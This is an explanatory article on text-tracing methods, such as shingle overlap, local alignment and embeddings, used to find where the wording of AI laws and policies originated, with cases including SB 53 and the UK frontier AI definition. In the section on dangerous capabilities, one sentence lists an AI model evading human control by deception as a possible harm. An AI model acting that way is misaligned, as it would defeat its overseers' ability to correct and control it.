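# Tracing advocacy language into AI laws and company policies

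## What text tracing is and what it can be used to show

Text tracing means comparing dated documents to find out where the wording of a law, declaration or policy came from. Researchers and journalists use it to study AI regulation because the field's vocabulary is new, and because institutes, companies and campaign groups often had definitions and draft clauses ready when governments began to write rules. A comparison can establish quite firmly that two texts share words, but showing that a group's ideas shaped a law is harder and usually takes evidence from outside the texts.

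A British case from 2023 illustrates the difficulty. In July, *Frontier AI Regulation*, a post by Anderljung, Schuett and Trager for the Centre for the Governance of AI, an Oxford-based research non-profit, defined "frontier AI models" as highly capable foundation models that might have "dangerous capabilities that are sufficient to severely threaten public safety and global security". (Foundation models are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks.) In September the British government renamed its Foundation Model Taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce, and the Centre's definition appeared word for word in news of the change. Making Science Public's *Frontier AI* (2023), a blog post on the history of the phrase, attributes the sentence to the government's announcement, which would mean that the government described its own policy in a think tank's language.

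A closer look weakens the case. In the newspaper report by O'Callaghan (2023), *UK sets up Frontier Taskforce to tackle AI's threats*, the sentence is in the reporter's own words, not in quotation marks. The minister's written statement, in UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023), refers only to systems that "could pose significant risks to public safety and global security". So the institute and the minister share five words at the end of a sentence. A civil servant might have taken them from the institute or written them unprompted, since "public safety" and "global security" are both everyday terms in government. Anderljung had earlier worked on secondment in the UK Cabinet Office, according to Lawfare's page on Markus Anderljung, which gives a possible route for the phrase but doesn't show that anyone copied it. Even if somebody in Whitehall did, it would still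 be unclear whether the taskforce would otherwise have had a different name, let alone a different job.

### Overlap, borrowing and influence

The British case mixes three separate claims. *Overlap* is the observed fact that two documents share wording, whatever the reason. *Borrowing* is the claim that the later document's drafters took wording from the earlier one, directly or through a third text. *Influence* is the claim that the later document's content would have been different without the earlier text or its authors.

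Overlap, borrowing and influence are increasingly strong claims, and each needs evidence that the one before does not. Anyone who has both documents can check for overlap. To argue for borrowing, a researcher also has to know which text came first, whether the later drafters could have seen the earlier one, and whether the wording is unusual enough that two people would be unlikely to come up with it independently. To argue for influence, a researcher has to compare the law with what it would have been otherwise, using evidence from earlier drafts, correspondence or the recollections of people who took part.

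Two documents can share wording because the wording in both came from a third. Suppose an institute publishes a paper in March that defines an "AI incident" in a twenty-word sentence, and a ministry issues a rule in June with the same twenty words. Both the institute and the ministry's lawyers copied the sentence from an older technical standard, and the lawyers never opened the institute's paper. A comparison program will flag the match between the paper and the rule, even though the ministry borrowed nothing from the institute.

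Suppose a senator announces in January that AI developers should have to report serious incidents within three days. In March, the institute publishes a paper with a paragraph containing that rule, and the senator's aide, who has a bill due that evening, pastes it in. The aide borrowed the text, which improved the bill's wording and saved about an hour's work, but the bill would have had a three-day reporting rule anyway.

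Memon, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education*, compared the advice on AI that 35 US states and Puerto Rico had issued to schools with guidance from TeachAI, a non-profit. They found TeachAI's template word for word in Wyoming's guidance, and adapted versions in West Virginia's and Utah's. Across the documents they counted 6,239 shared ten-word phrases. These phrases overlap, so a single copied passage of 100 words contains 91 of them. The count also doesn't show who copied whom, since it would be the same if TeachAI had copied from the states. It is much more likely that the states copied from TeachAI, because TeachAI offered its text as a template. Occasionally the drafters name their source, as when Wisconsin's officials marked some of their material as "borrowed from" Washington State.

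Influence is less clear in this case. Memon and colleagues argue that many states are in effect outsourcing policy work to outside organisations. They may well be right, but a count of shared phrases is not enough to show this. Data privacy, for instance, comes up in 97% of the state documents, but federal student-privacy law would probably have led states to include it even without a template.

Influence can also occur without shared wording. An adviser may persuade a minister in conversation, or drafters may keep an idea and change its name. The US executive order on AI of October 2023 refers to "dual-use" foundation models where others wrote of frontier models, as Forrest points out in *The Knowns and Unknowns of Crossing the AI Frontier*. Searching the order for "frontier" therefore wouldn't show whether its drafters drew on earlier papers.

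### The documents and who writes them

To judge whether one group could have copied from another, a researcher needs some idea of who drafts which documents, and the person or organization named on the cover may not have written the text.

An *advocacy paper* argues for a policy. Staff of a research institute or campaign group usually write it, sometimes with outside co-authors. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023), the white paper that the July 2023 post summarised, has 24 authors, including academics, lawyers and employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Wording that a journalist credits to a think tank may therefore come partly from a company. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged this problem in their post and called readers' suspicion of company bias "healthy".

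A *model bill* is template legislation that an outside group writes for lawmakers to introduce. Civil-rights organisations, business-friendly policy networks and individual companies have all written model bills on AI. The *CNTR AISLE Framework V1* (2025), from CNTR at Brown University, lists one from each.

A *consultation comment* is a submission to a public body that has asked for views, and almost anyone can send one. When the White House science office asked about national AI priorities, the Centre for the Governance of AI submitted *National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues), which called for specific regulation of frontier models. In US federal rulemaking, an agency publishes a proposed rule, invites comments, and must consider them before it issues the final version. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) collects 42.3 million of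 these comments, submitted between 2016 and 2026 by individuals, companies, law firms, unions and advocacy groups. Many comments match each other because campaigns hand out templates that thousands of people sign.

The same study roughly estimates how often agencies copy commenters' wording into rules. *Uptake* means that a final text contains wording that a commenter proposed and the earlier draft lacked. Among comments that the researchers matched to a provision the agency modified, about 11% had their wording taken directly into the rule. Among those matched to a provision the agency added, the share was 26%. These percentages are approximate because a language model classified the comments, and people who checked 70 of its direct-uptake decisions confirmed 80% of them. The results suggest that copying from outsiders is an ordinary part of rulemaking and not in itself a sign of wrongdoing.

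A *statute* is a law that a legislature has passed. Legislators put their names to it, but aides, committee staff and government lawyers do much of the writing, and the text may change beyond recognition before it passes. *Cracking the black box of lawmaking* (Wilkerson, Smith and Stramp, 2015) gives the example of a seven-page US bill on mortgage subsidies for service personnel, which had become the Patient Protection and Affordable Care Act, at more than 900 pages, by the time Congress enacted it. In such a case, it makes more sense to ask where a given passage came from than to ask who wrote "the bill".

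An *executive order* is a directive from the head of the executive branch. In the United States, White House staff and agency lawyers draft it and the president signs it. The government generally doesn't publish drafts, so researchers have no earlier versions to compare with the final text.

A *summit declaration* is a joint statement by governments. Officials of the host country normally draft a text, which the other delegations then negotiate. Outsiders may be heard well before those negotiations. Ahead of the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, officials held discussions with other countries and leading AI developers, and the responsible minister hosted a roundtable with civil society groups, according to the UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The same document says its definition of frontier AI built on existing ones from "various civil society and corporate actors".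 This suggests borrowing, but the document doesn't name any of the actors.

A *company safety policy* sets out how an AI developer will test its models and what it will do if the results are worrying. The company's staff write it, and oversight may be internal as well. At Google DeepMind, for example, an in-house AGI Safety Council reviews how the company carries out its Frontier Safety Framework, according to *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*. A trace can start or end with one of these policies, because company staff read the institutes' papers and legislators looking for workable language can read the companies' policies.

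### Three terms from AI regulation

Much of the wording that people have tried to trace concerns which AI models a rule should cover.

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. "General-purpose" means that the same model can write software, summarise a contract and answer a question about chemistry. A model that qualified in 2023 may be unremarkable three years later, and each law sets its own cutoff. Some definitions also require that a model could be dangerous, as the institute's did. The British government had adopted a definition by October 2023 that refers only to capability, and GO-Science (2023), the UK Government Office for Science, used it in its work on future risks. A leading model that could harm nobody would meet the British definition but not the institute's.

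Such differences matter because a statutory definition decides who has to obey the law. They also help researchers trace text. LawAI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* reviewed 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI. With so many definitions to choose from, when two drafters use the same one, that is evidence of a link between their texts, though weaker evidence if the definition was already well known.

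A *dangerous capability* is an ability of an AI model that could cause severe harm. Anderljung and colleagues gave the examples of helping a non-expert make a biological or chemical weapon, carrying out cyberattacks of unprecedented power, and evading human control by deception. Such abilities are difficult to regulate because they can appear without warning, and developers may not know that a model has one until somebody tests for it. Many of the precautions that Anderljung and colleagues proposed would have to start before anyone knew whether a model had such an ability, so they defined frontier models by what the models *could* do.

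A *compute threshold* is a way around the same difficulty. It is an amount of computation used in training, counted in arithmetic operations (FLOP), above which a rule applies to a model. Developers can estimate this amount before training begins, when there is no model to test. Anderljung and colleagues suggested a very large amount of computation as an initial way to identify the models of concern, but warned that better data or algorithms could produce an equally capable model with less. Such thresholds go out of date. In the 1990s, US export controls set the threshold for "high-performance computers" at 195 million theoretical operations per second, and LawAI notes that the authorities had to update it six times within a decade. That threshold applied to a machine's speed, whereas a compute threshold in AI law applies to the total computation used to train one model.

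### Where the methods come from and who uses them

None of the techniques began with AI policy, and some came from outside law. Programs that look for plagiarism in student essays commonly cut each text into short runs of words and count the runs that two texts share. The school study uses the same approach with ten-word phrases. Biologists needed a method that could match related genes or proteins despite a few insertions and deletions. In 1981 Temple Smith and Michael Waterman published one that finds the best-matching stretches within two long molecular sequences. It adds points where the sequences agree and subtracts points where they do not, so two stretches can still score well if they differ in a few places. DSSG's *Legislative Influence Detector (LID)*, a tool for comparing bills with one another and with model legislation, applies the Smith-Waterman method to words.

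Political scientists had long studied how laws spread from state to state, which they call *policy diffusion*, and text gave them a new kind of evidence. *Detecting and Modeling Local Text Reuse* (Smith, Cordell and colleagues, 2014) presented software for finding passages that recur within longer documents. *Text reuse* is the appearance of the same or nearly the same passage in two documents. The team, which included literary scholars, tried the software on nineteenth-century American newspapers, which reprinted one another freely. Three of its members then applied the approach to Congress. Very few bills in Congress become law, but *Tracing the Flow of Policy Ideas in Legislatures* (Wilkerson, Smith and Stramp, 2015) pointed out that those that do often contain language from bills that failed. By 2025 there was a fairly standard method for studying outside groups, which *Agent-Enhanced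 Large Language Models for Researching Political Institutions* (2025) summarizes: find the model bills, collect a large body of legislation to search (the *corpus*), and run a text-reuse algorithm over both.

Software is useful for tracing text in AI policy mostly because there are so many bills to compare. *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2026), a joint report by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and Brown University, examined 1,804 state and federal bills introduced between January 2023 and mid-April 2025. Comparing each bill with every other would mean more than 1.6 million pairs. The report was meant to help legislative staff see which bills closely resemble a template and deserve a careful reading. The ACLU itself campaigns on AI legislation, which could influence which templates it chooses to look for, but others can rerun the comparison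 because the bills are public.

Reporters tend to start from a single document. Recorded Future News obtained a model bill that the human-resources software company Workday had reportedly promoted, and identified six state bills that resembled it. Pham and colleagues, in *Making Sense of AI Policy Using Computational Tools* (2026), later found another, in Oklahoma, by searching their larger collection. Lobbying watchdogs similarly compare a company's written requests with successive drafts of a law. Academics more often look for general patterns, such as whether states learn from their neighbours or from national organisations. People who don't want to run an algorithm can use tools such as the public database of pending AI bills that Brown University (2026) launched in March 2026. It includes assessments by trained evaluators and is intended for lawmakers, journalists and the public.

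Which results are useful depends on who is asking. A reporter wants to know who wrote the passage. A legislative aide may care more about the few words that do not match, because the sponsor of a copied bill can change its effect by altering one definition.

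## Stating the claim and collecting dated documents

The claim that "safety groups wrote this law" is too vague to test because it doesn't specify which groups, which words or how the words got there. A testable version identifies a passage, its supposed source, and how and when the wording got from one to the other. An example is the claim that the definition of a frontier model in a 2025 state law came from an institute's July 2023 paper, and that the bill's drafters took it from a letter the institute sent them in spring 2025.

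Each of these details gives a researcher a way to disprove the claim. If a 2022 bill already contained the same definition, the paper wasn't the original source. If the letter arrived after the definition had entered the bill, the drafters got the definition some other way. The vague version has no such details to check, so almost any resemblance between the law and a safety group's paper will seem to confirm it.

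The route is usually the hardest part to document, though historians sometimes have records of what a writer read. *Quantitative Intertextuality from the Digital Humanities Perspective* (2025), a survey of research on shared text, describes work that started from the London Library's records of the books John Stuart Mill borrowed and donated, then measured how much of their text reappeared in his own writing. Those records are evidence that Mill knew the books, whatever the text comparison finds. For legislative aides, emails, meeting logs and witness lists can serve the same purpose.

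### Choosing the unit

The claim should name a passage rather than a whole bill, because a bill can keep its number while its text is replaced. The Affordable Care Act, the US health reform of 2010, began as a seven-page mortgage bill introduced by Congressman Charles Rangel. The Senate took out the mortgage text and put in its health plan. A researcher who followed the bill by its number would therefore credit the reform to Rangel, who had little to do with the new text.

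Wilkerson and colleagues traced provisions instead. They collected every version of every bill from the Congress of 2009–10 (28,891 versions of 11,081 bills) and split them into 119,704 distinct sections. Sections are a convenient unit because, under US drafting rules, each should contain as nearly as possible a single proposition. Comparing every section with every other would have meant scoring 7.2 billion pairs, so the team ignored phrases that occurred more than 100 times and kept only pairs that still shared at least five ten-word phrases. They scored the remaining 1.6 million pairs with the Smith-Waterman method.

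A shared passage counted only if it contained a "policy idea", meaning it set out what governments, companies or citizens can or cannot do. Three readers labelled 3,400 matches by hand. The team used the labels to choose a cutoff score and to train a program that removes boilerplate, the standard legal wording that recurs in unrelated documents. On the labelled sample, this procedure caught 97% of the shared ideas, but about a third of the matches it reported were wrong. Most of the errors were boilerplate, so the team gave the program more examples of it before running the main analysis.

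Of the Act's 432 substantive sections, 312 matched sections of 204 earlier bills, and only four of those bills had become law on their own. Republicans had sponsored about a quarter of the 204, though every Republican in Congress opposed the Act. One provision, which requires employers to give nursing mothers breaks to express milk, closely follows a bill by Senator Jeff Merkley that never left committee. Yet the shared passages cover only 59% of the section in his bill and 55% of the section in the Act. A comparison of whole documents would miss a match of that size among 900 pages. There is also evidence outside the texts, because Representative Carolyn Maloney, who had introduced an identical bill in the House, wrote on her website that she and Merkley had got the provision into the Act.

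Unusually, the Act's health text entered the bill as a single late amendment, so the earlier bills clearly came first. Most laws have published versions months or years before they pass, and other bills can copy from those. A researcher should compare the supposed source with the first version that contains the provision, because comparing it with the final law could get the direction of copying backwards.

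A search also can't find a source that nobody put in the corpus. The requirement that individuals buy health insurance goes back at least to Republican bills of 1993. Mitt Romney, who supported a similar requirement as governor of Massachusetts, said he got the idea from Newt Gingrich, who got it from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. A corpus of bills from 2009 and 2010 contains neither the 1993 bills nor the think tank's papers, so the earliest match in that corpus would not be the origin of the requirement.

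Omnibus bills, which combine many unrelated measures, are another reason to trace individual provisions. According to LegBranch's *Machine learning improves our understanding of how laws are made*, about half of the bills that become US law do so inside other bills. Measures are often added to the annual defence bill because Congress has to pass it. Anyone tracing a failed AI bill should search that year's defence bill before concluding that the text never became law.

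### Which documents to collect

The collection should start with every version of the target text and every amendment, including those that were never adopted. In September 2009 Paul Kanjorski, who chaired a House subcommittee, published a draft bill on credit rating agencies. In the transcript of a hearing on the draft, the House Financial Services Committee's *Reforming Credit Rating Agencies* (2010), he says he took many provisions from the Obama administration's proposal and others from Senator Jack Reed. By mid-October he had issued a new draft without most of the controversial proposals, according to the news report *House Financial Services Committee passes rating agency bill*. A researcher with only the October draft wouldn't know what Kanjorski had dropped, or have reason to ask who had objected to it.

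Hearing testimony and written comments show what outsiders proposed and when. Agencies usually file the comments they receive in consultation dockets, while congressional committees post some letters on their own pages. For example, the House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats' page *H.R. 3053, Nuclear Waste Policy Amendments Act of 2018* (2017) has letters about the bill from a union federation, an electrical workers' union and the US Air Force.

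The corpus needs papers by rival groups as well as the suspected source. If it contains only one institute's papers, the search can't find any other source, even if three trade associations used the same sentence. The corpus also needs earlier laws, because drafters like to reuse wording that courts and agencies already understand. A researcher also needs control texts, such as road safety bills from the same legislature. If the institute's paper matches the control texts about as often as it matches the AI bill, the matches are probably just common legal wording.

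Most of the public material is in legislative databases: Congress.gov for federal bills, state legislatures' sites, and EUR-Lex for EU law. Some committees do part of the comparison themselves. The House Rules Committee's *H.R. 3053—Nuclear Waste Policy Amendments Act of 2018* (2018) includes a print that compares the bill as reported with a later version. Official lists of related bills are less dependable. Congress's research service linked 13 bills to the Affordable Care Act, but Wilkerson and colleagues found that five of them contributed nothing to it.

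Private correspondence is harder to obtain. Freedom-of-information requests can produce emails between officials and lobbyists, although the US Congress is exempt from the federal law and agencies often withhold drafts. Leaks can fill some of the gaps, but the leaker chose which documents to leave out, and the recipient has to check that the rest are genuine.

### Linking testimony to bills

Testimony is attractive evidence because it is public, dated and attached to a named speaker. Lerner's Duke University dissertation, *Using Ideas As My Maps* (2017), used it to study whom Congress listens to on financial law. For the Dodd-Frank Act, the main US reform after the financial crisis, Lerner collected about 12,000 speeches from some 60 hearings, along with five versions of the bill. Lerner used a plagiarism program to find runs of at least five matching words, allowing some near matches, then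 removed agency names, turns of phrase and other uninformative matches by hand.

Speeches on complex topics shared more text with the bill than speeches on simple ones. Speeches by academics and people who lived around Washington also tended to share more than those by other speakers. When Lerner extended the comparison to four financial laws, the proportion of speeches with a match ranged from 2% for the 2008 bank bailout to 16% for a 1999 law that loosened restrictions on banks. He concludes that Congress borrows experts' words mainly when a subject is complicated, and he does not consider the bailout complicated.

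This is plausible, but a speech and a bill about regulating derivatives will share five-word runs simply because both need the same technical terms. Some witnesses may also have been quoting the bill, since Lerner's Dodd-Frank hearings ran until July 2010 and the House bill had been public since December 2009.

The interpretation of Lerner's main example depends on who the speaker was. Bill Foster called for standard terminology in credit ratings, so that a given rating would imply the same risk of default for municipal and corporate bonds. A section of the House bill ordered a study of almost exactly this proposal. Lerner describes Foster as a PhD and a member of a task force, but an Illinois congressman called Bill Foster sat on the House Financial Services Committee. If he was the speaker, as seems likely, the example shows a legislator's own idea appearing in a bill, with no outside expert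 involved. By May 2010 much the same clause was also in a Senate amendment, which Hamilton (2010) described on his blog, so the wording could have reached the final Act by at least two routes.

Even a witness's statement may have another author. E&E News reported that an oil lobbyist had helped write the prepared remarks of two small oil and gas operators who testified against a methane fee. A researcher who relied only on the witnesses' names would wrongly count them as two independent sources.

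### Getting the dates right

Testimony can shape a provision only if the drafters hear it before they settle the text, and official dates make it easy to get that order wrong. In *From Debate to Statute*, Bosley, Esterling and Park (2026) used a language model to link testimony to changes in a nuclear waste bill. They compared the bill as introduced on 26 June 2017 with the version the committee reported on 30 November. The hearing they examined, on 26 September, seems to fall between the two. They credited one witness with the idea for an exception that allows temporary storage when a decision on a permanent site is "imminent".

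But the committee had already voted. It ordered the bill reported on 28 June, according to a letter in the Congressional Record (2018), and passed an amended text that day by 49 votes to 4, according to the campaign group Beyond Nuclear's page *H.R. 3053, the Nuclear Waste Policy Amendments Act of 2017*. Committees normally report the text they voted on and file the printed version later. Unless somebody changed the provision after the vote, the witness was commenting on wording that already existed. The wording itself could not have settled the matter either, since only one of the 82 links that Bosley and colleagues found involved verbatim or near-verbatim language.

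An institute may circulate a draft paper among officials for months before publishing it, so a bill from May can borrow from a paper published in July. For each supposed source, researchers should record both the publication date and the earliest date on which they can show that someone outside the institute had the text. They need evidence for the earlier date, because otherwise they could defend any claim whose dates don't fit by assuming that the draft had circulated privately.

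Web pages are harder to date because their owners can change them without notice. The press release *Donnelly proposal to strengthen oversight of credit rating agencies adopted in committee* (2009), from the office of Congressman Joe Donnelly, describes an amendment he offered "today", in October 2009. The copy in a government web archive dates from December 2010, which proves that the text was online by then, but the October date comes only from the office itself. When two archived copies differ, somebody edited the page between captures. Researchers should also save a dated copy of every page the day they find it, since the archive may not have one.

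### Scanning errors and translations

Comparison programs can miss a copied passage because of a flaw in the file. A program that looks for shared runs of ten words will miss a 19-word sentence if a scanner misreads its tenth word, because every ten-word run in the sentence includes that word. Text added by the printer can also interrupt a passage. In the transcript of the Kanjorski hearing, a printer's line of dates and file numbers splits the word "liability" at a page break. Lines like this appear throughout printed congressional hearings, so they can also create false matches between otherwise unrelated hearings. A researcher has to remove them before running a comparison.

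EU laws exist in 24 official languages, all equally authoritative. If a German trade association proposes a sentence in German and officials negotiate the law in English, the final English text may contain only a translation of it. The German version of the law may not match the proposal either, because an EU translator will have worked from the English. It is best to compare texts in the language of the negotiations, translating the proposal if necessary, and to look for details that survive translation, such as numbers, the order of a list or an unusual exception. Before adoption, the EU's lawyer-linguists also revise the wording and often renumber the articles, so a match may appear only in an earlier draft.

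### Documents that nobody can collect

Some of the most important proposals are never written down. Suppose a campaign group publishes ten draft clauses and legislators adopt two, while a company suggests four changes by phone and legislators adopt three. Someone tracing the text would credit the group with two clauses and the company with none. Groups that publish their proposals therefore look more influential than those that make them privately. Collecting more public documents doesn't correct this, because they come from the groups that were already visible.

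Wording that seems to come from a public document can actually come from a private conversation. Lerner suggests that personal connections may explain why speakers from the Washington area have a higher rate of shared text. If so, some of them may have given their wording to congressional staff in private, and the testimony is only the surviving record of it.

Official records have gaps as well. When Wilkerson and colleagues searched for the sources of Dodd-Frank, they missed a major Senate bill because they compared only the "as introduced" versions of bills, and Congress had never published that version of this one. Bosley and colleagues warn that systematically missing hearings could bias estimates of influence. Researchers can reduce the problem by listing the documents they looked for and couldn't get, and by checking lobbying registers and officials' calendars, which often show that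 a meeting took place but rarely what anyone asked for. Careful researchers then limit their conclusions to the groups whose proposals were available to compare.

### An example: from a 2023 paper to a 2025 law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), became law in September 2025. A researcher might want to test whether its definition of "frontier model" came from *Frontier AI Regulation*, the July 2023 white paper by Anderljung and colleagues, through the staff of Scott Wiener, the state senator who introduced the bill. The table lists the documents for this test.

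| Document | Reason for collecting it |
|---|---|
| The July 2023 paper and any earlier drafts | To fix the exact wording and the earliest date on which the bill's drafters could have seen it |
| Every version of SB 53, with amendments | To find the date on which the definition entered the bill, and any later changes to it |
| SB 1047, Wiener's AI safety bill of 2024, which the governor vetoed | The drafters may have reused their own wording |
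| The US executive order on AI of October 2023 | It offered another definition that the drafters could have copied |
| Definitions of foundation models from before July 2023 | The paper and the law may both have drawn on an older text |
| Company safety policies and rival groups' papers, 2023–25 | Another source may match the law as well or better |
| Committee analyses, testimony, and letters for and against the bill | Someone may have proposed the definition, or named its source, before the amendment |
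| Emails, calendars and lobbying reports | To establish a route between the paper's contributors and the senator's staff |
| AI bills from other states, 2023–25 | To see whether the definition was already in common use |
| California bills on unrelated subjects | To identify phrases that come from the state's drafting habits |

The researcher should collect the versions of SB 53 first, to find out when the definition entered the bill. That date rules out as a source any document that nobody outside its authors' circle had seen by then. If the 2024 bill contains the same wording, the researcher has to restart the search with the date it appeared there as the cutoff.

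## Finding shared passages and deciding which ones count

Once the documents are in hand, a program can search them for shared wording. Programs differ mainly in how much rewording they tolerate. The strictest find little besides exact copies, and the loosest also report passages that merely concern the same subject. Suppose a campaign group's model bill contains this clause:

> A large developer shall publish a safety framework on its website each year.

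A few months later, a state bill contains this one:

> A large developer must publish a written safety framework on its website each year.

If the drafter copied the clause, their only changes were replacing "shall" with "must" and adding "written". Most people would notice the resemblance at once, but some programs would fail to detect it.

### Shared runs of words

The simplest method counts shared runs of words, as plagiarism checkers do. A run of *n* consecutive words is called an n-gram or shingle. The 13-word model clause contains 11 three-word shingles, from "a large developer" to "website each year", and the bill's 14-word clause contains 12. The clauses share six: "a large developer", "safety framework on", "framework on its", "on its website", "its website each" and "website each year".

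In 1997 Broder, in *On the resemblance and containment of documents*, defined two ways to turn such a count into a score. Resemblance, now usually called *Jaccard similarity*, divides the number of shared shingles by the number of different shingles in the two texts together. *Containment* divides it by the number in one of the texts. If A is the set of shingles in the model clause and B the set in the bill's clause:

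Jaccard similarity = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B| = 6 / (11 + 12 − 6) = 6/17 ≈ 0.35

Containment of A in B = |A ∩ B| / |A| = 6/11 ≈ 0.55

Containment is usually more useful than Jaccard similarity for tracing a clause. If a 10,000-word bill included the whole model clause unchanged, the containment would be 1, but the Jaccard similarity would be about 0.001 because nearly all the bill's shingles come from the rest of its text.

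Small edits can lower these scores sharply, because changing a word breaks every shingle that includes it. Replacing "shall" breaks three of the model clause's 11 shingles, and inserting "written" breaks two more. Longer shingles break even more easily. The longest run the two clauses share is seven words, so a search for ten-word shingles would find nothing. Very short shingles produce false matches, because phrases like "on its website" appear in bills on unrelated subjects.

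Researchers measure this trade-off with *precision*, the share of reported matches that are real, and *recall*, the share of real matches that are reported. *From transcription to semantic corpus analysis* (2026) measured both for Passim, a program that looks for shared n-grams and then aligns the text around them. The test was to find Augustine's uses of the Bible in his *De Trinitate*, many of which are inexact. With the default settings, which require long exact runs, Passim's precision was 99% but its recall was 6%. Tuning it to accept shorter runs raised recall to 44% but lowered precision to 50%. Bills probably contain more exact copying than theology does, so these figures don't apply directly to them, but they show how much the results can depend on the settings.

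Comparing full sets of shingles is slow when there are millions of documents. *MinHash*, which grew out of Broder's work, keeps a small sample of each document's shingles instead. A program uses a formula to give each shingle a number that is effectively random but always the same for that shingle. The lowest number in the two example clauses is equally likely to belong to any of their 17 different shingles. Six of those shingles are in both clauses, so the chance that the lowest number belongs to a shared shingle is 6/17, which is the Jaccard similarity. For long documents, the program takes the 100 or so lowest numbers across the two documents and uses the proportion found in both as its estimate.

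With 100 samples and a true similarity of 0.35, the estimate is typically off by about 0.05. Broder considered 100 samples reasonable for practical use, and they take up less than a kilobyte per document. He and his colleagues used the technique to group more than 30 million web pages by similarity. Like ordinary shingles, it misses reworded text. Broder warned that it gives unreliable estimates of whether a very short document is contained in a much longer one, because the sample includes too few of the short document's shingles. For the same reason, it can easily miss one copied clause in a long bill, so researchers should split bills into sections before using it.

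### Local alignment

The Smith-Waterman method copes better with small edits. It fills in a grid with a row for each word of one text and a column for each word of the other. The number in each cell, H(i, j), is the best score for any matching stretch that ends at word i of the first text and word j of the second. It is the largest of four values:

- H(i−1, j−1) + s, which pairs the two words. Here s is a reward if they are the same and a penalty if they differ.
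- H(i−1, j) − g, which skips a word in the first text at a cost of g.
- H(i, j−1) − g, which skips a word in the second text.
- 0, which abandons the stretch and lets a new one start.

The alignment is "local" because the score can't fall below zero. Even if two bills have nothing in common for 50 pages, the score for a copied paragraph on page 51 starts from zero. When the grid is full, the program finds the highest number and works backwards from it until it reaches a zero, and the path it follows is the best match.

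The Legislative Influence Detector, as DSSG describes it, adds two points for each matching word and subtracts one for each mismatch or skipped word. With this scoring, the example clauses align as follows.

| Model clause | State bill | Points | Running score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a large developer | a large developer | 3 × 2 = 6 | 6 |
| shall | must | −1 | 5 |
| publish a | publish a | 2 × 2 = 4 | 9 |
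| (skipped word) | written | −1 | 8 |
| safety framework on its website each year | safety framework on its website each year | 7 × 2 = 14 | 22 |

The edited version scores 85% of the 26 points that an exact copy of the model clause would get, but its containment score is 0.55. A raw alignment score means little unless the reader knows the point system. The same two clauses score 31 if a match earns three points, a mismatch loses two and a skipped word loses three.

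Alignment can only match words that come in the same order. If the drafter had moved "each year" to the start of the sentence, those two words would not have matched. The method is also slow. Two bills of 10,000 words each require a grid of 100 million cells, and a large corpus contains billions of pairs.

### Edit distance, and what all three methods miss

*Edit distance* is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other. Turning the model clause into the bill's clause takes one substitution and one insertion, so the distance is 2. Dividing the distance by the length of the longer text and subtracting the result from 1 gives a similarity ratio of 1 − 2/14, or 0.86.

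This ratio is convenient for comparing two drafts of the same clause but poor for searching whole bills. Turning a 13-word clause into a 9,000-word bill takes at least 8,987 edits, so the ratio is close to zero even if the bill contains the clause word for word. It also treats a moved paragraph as one deletion and one insertion.

The table compares the model clause with the state bill's clause and three other invented versions.

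| Clause compared with the model clause | Jaccard similarity | Alignment score | Edit-distance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large developer must publish a written safety framework on its website each year. | 0.35 | 22 | 0.86 |
| A large developer may publish a written safety framework on its website each year. | 0.35 | 22 | 0.86 |
| A large retailer shall publish a privacy notice on its website each year. | 0.22 | 17 | 0.77 |
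| Companies that train frontier models have to put their safety policies online annually. | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The version with "may" makes the duty optional but gets the same scores as the version with "must". The clause about retailers has nothing to do with AI but scores fairly well, because legislators often write publication duties in this form. The last clause imposes nearly the same duty as the model but scores almost nothing. A drafter who wanted to hide the source could write a clause like this.

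In *Text reuse and Paraphrase Detection with Semantical Smith-Waterman Local Alignment*, Furnas proposed a partial remedy, penalizing a mismatch less when the two words have similar meanings. Ordinary alignment scores "the state of denial" and "the state of Michigan" as equally close to "the state of Ohio", while Furnas's version scores Michigan as closer. In tweets by members of Congress and their challengers, the method raised the scores of pairs that expressed the same sentiment in slightly different words. Furnas thought exact matching might still be the right choice for legislation, where replacing "shall" with "may" can change what a provision does.

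### Matching by meaning

To find full paraphrases, researchers use *sentence embeddings*. A language model converts each passage into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and is trained to produce similar lists for passages with similar meanings. A program then compares the lists for two passages, usually by cosine similarity, which is close to 1 when the lists are nearly proportional. This method would normally give the clause about companies and their safety policies a high similarity score with the model clause, despite the different wording.

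In *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2025*, Greiner-Petter, Fröbe and colleagues (2025) tested how well programs detect paraphrased text, using scientific articles in which language models had paraphrased paragraphs from other articles. An older program that looks for overlapping n-grams found 8% of the copied text. The best embedding model found 82%, with a precision of 58%. Detecting paraphrases matters for tracing laws because an aide or lobbyist can now have a chatbot reword a model bill in seconds.

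The newer embedding method isn't always better. When the same researchers then ran the programs on an older collection of plagiarism cases, the n-gram program got the best overall score. Its precision was 99% and its recall 35%, against 71% and 45% for the embedding model. The embedding model scored lower overall partly because the researchers had set it up to compare whole paragraphs, which didn't suit the older cases.

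The main weakness of embeddings is that they find similar content whether or not anyone copied it. *Bridging National and International Legal Data* (2026) used multilingual embeddings to look for articles of the Korean and French civil codes that correspond to articles of the Japanese one. A researcher could use the same technique to look for a German trade association's proposal in an English draft of an EU law. But two countries' inheritance rules may be close in meaning because every country has to deal with the property people leave when they die. A match between embeddings is a reason to read the two passages, but it is weak evidence of borrowing until someone has read them.

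Specialised legal models don't necessarily help. In *Retrieving Semantically Similar Decisions under Noisy Institutional Labels* (2025), a general-purpose embedding model was much better at finding similar decisions of the Czech Constitutional Court than a model the researchers had trained on about 30,000 court decisions.

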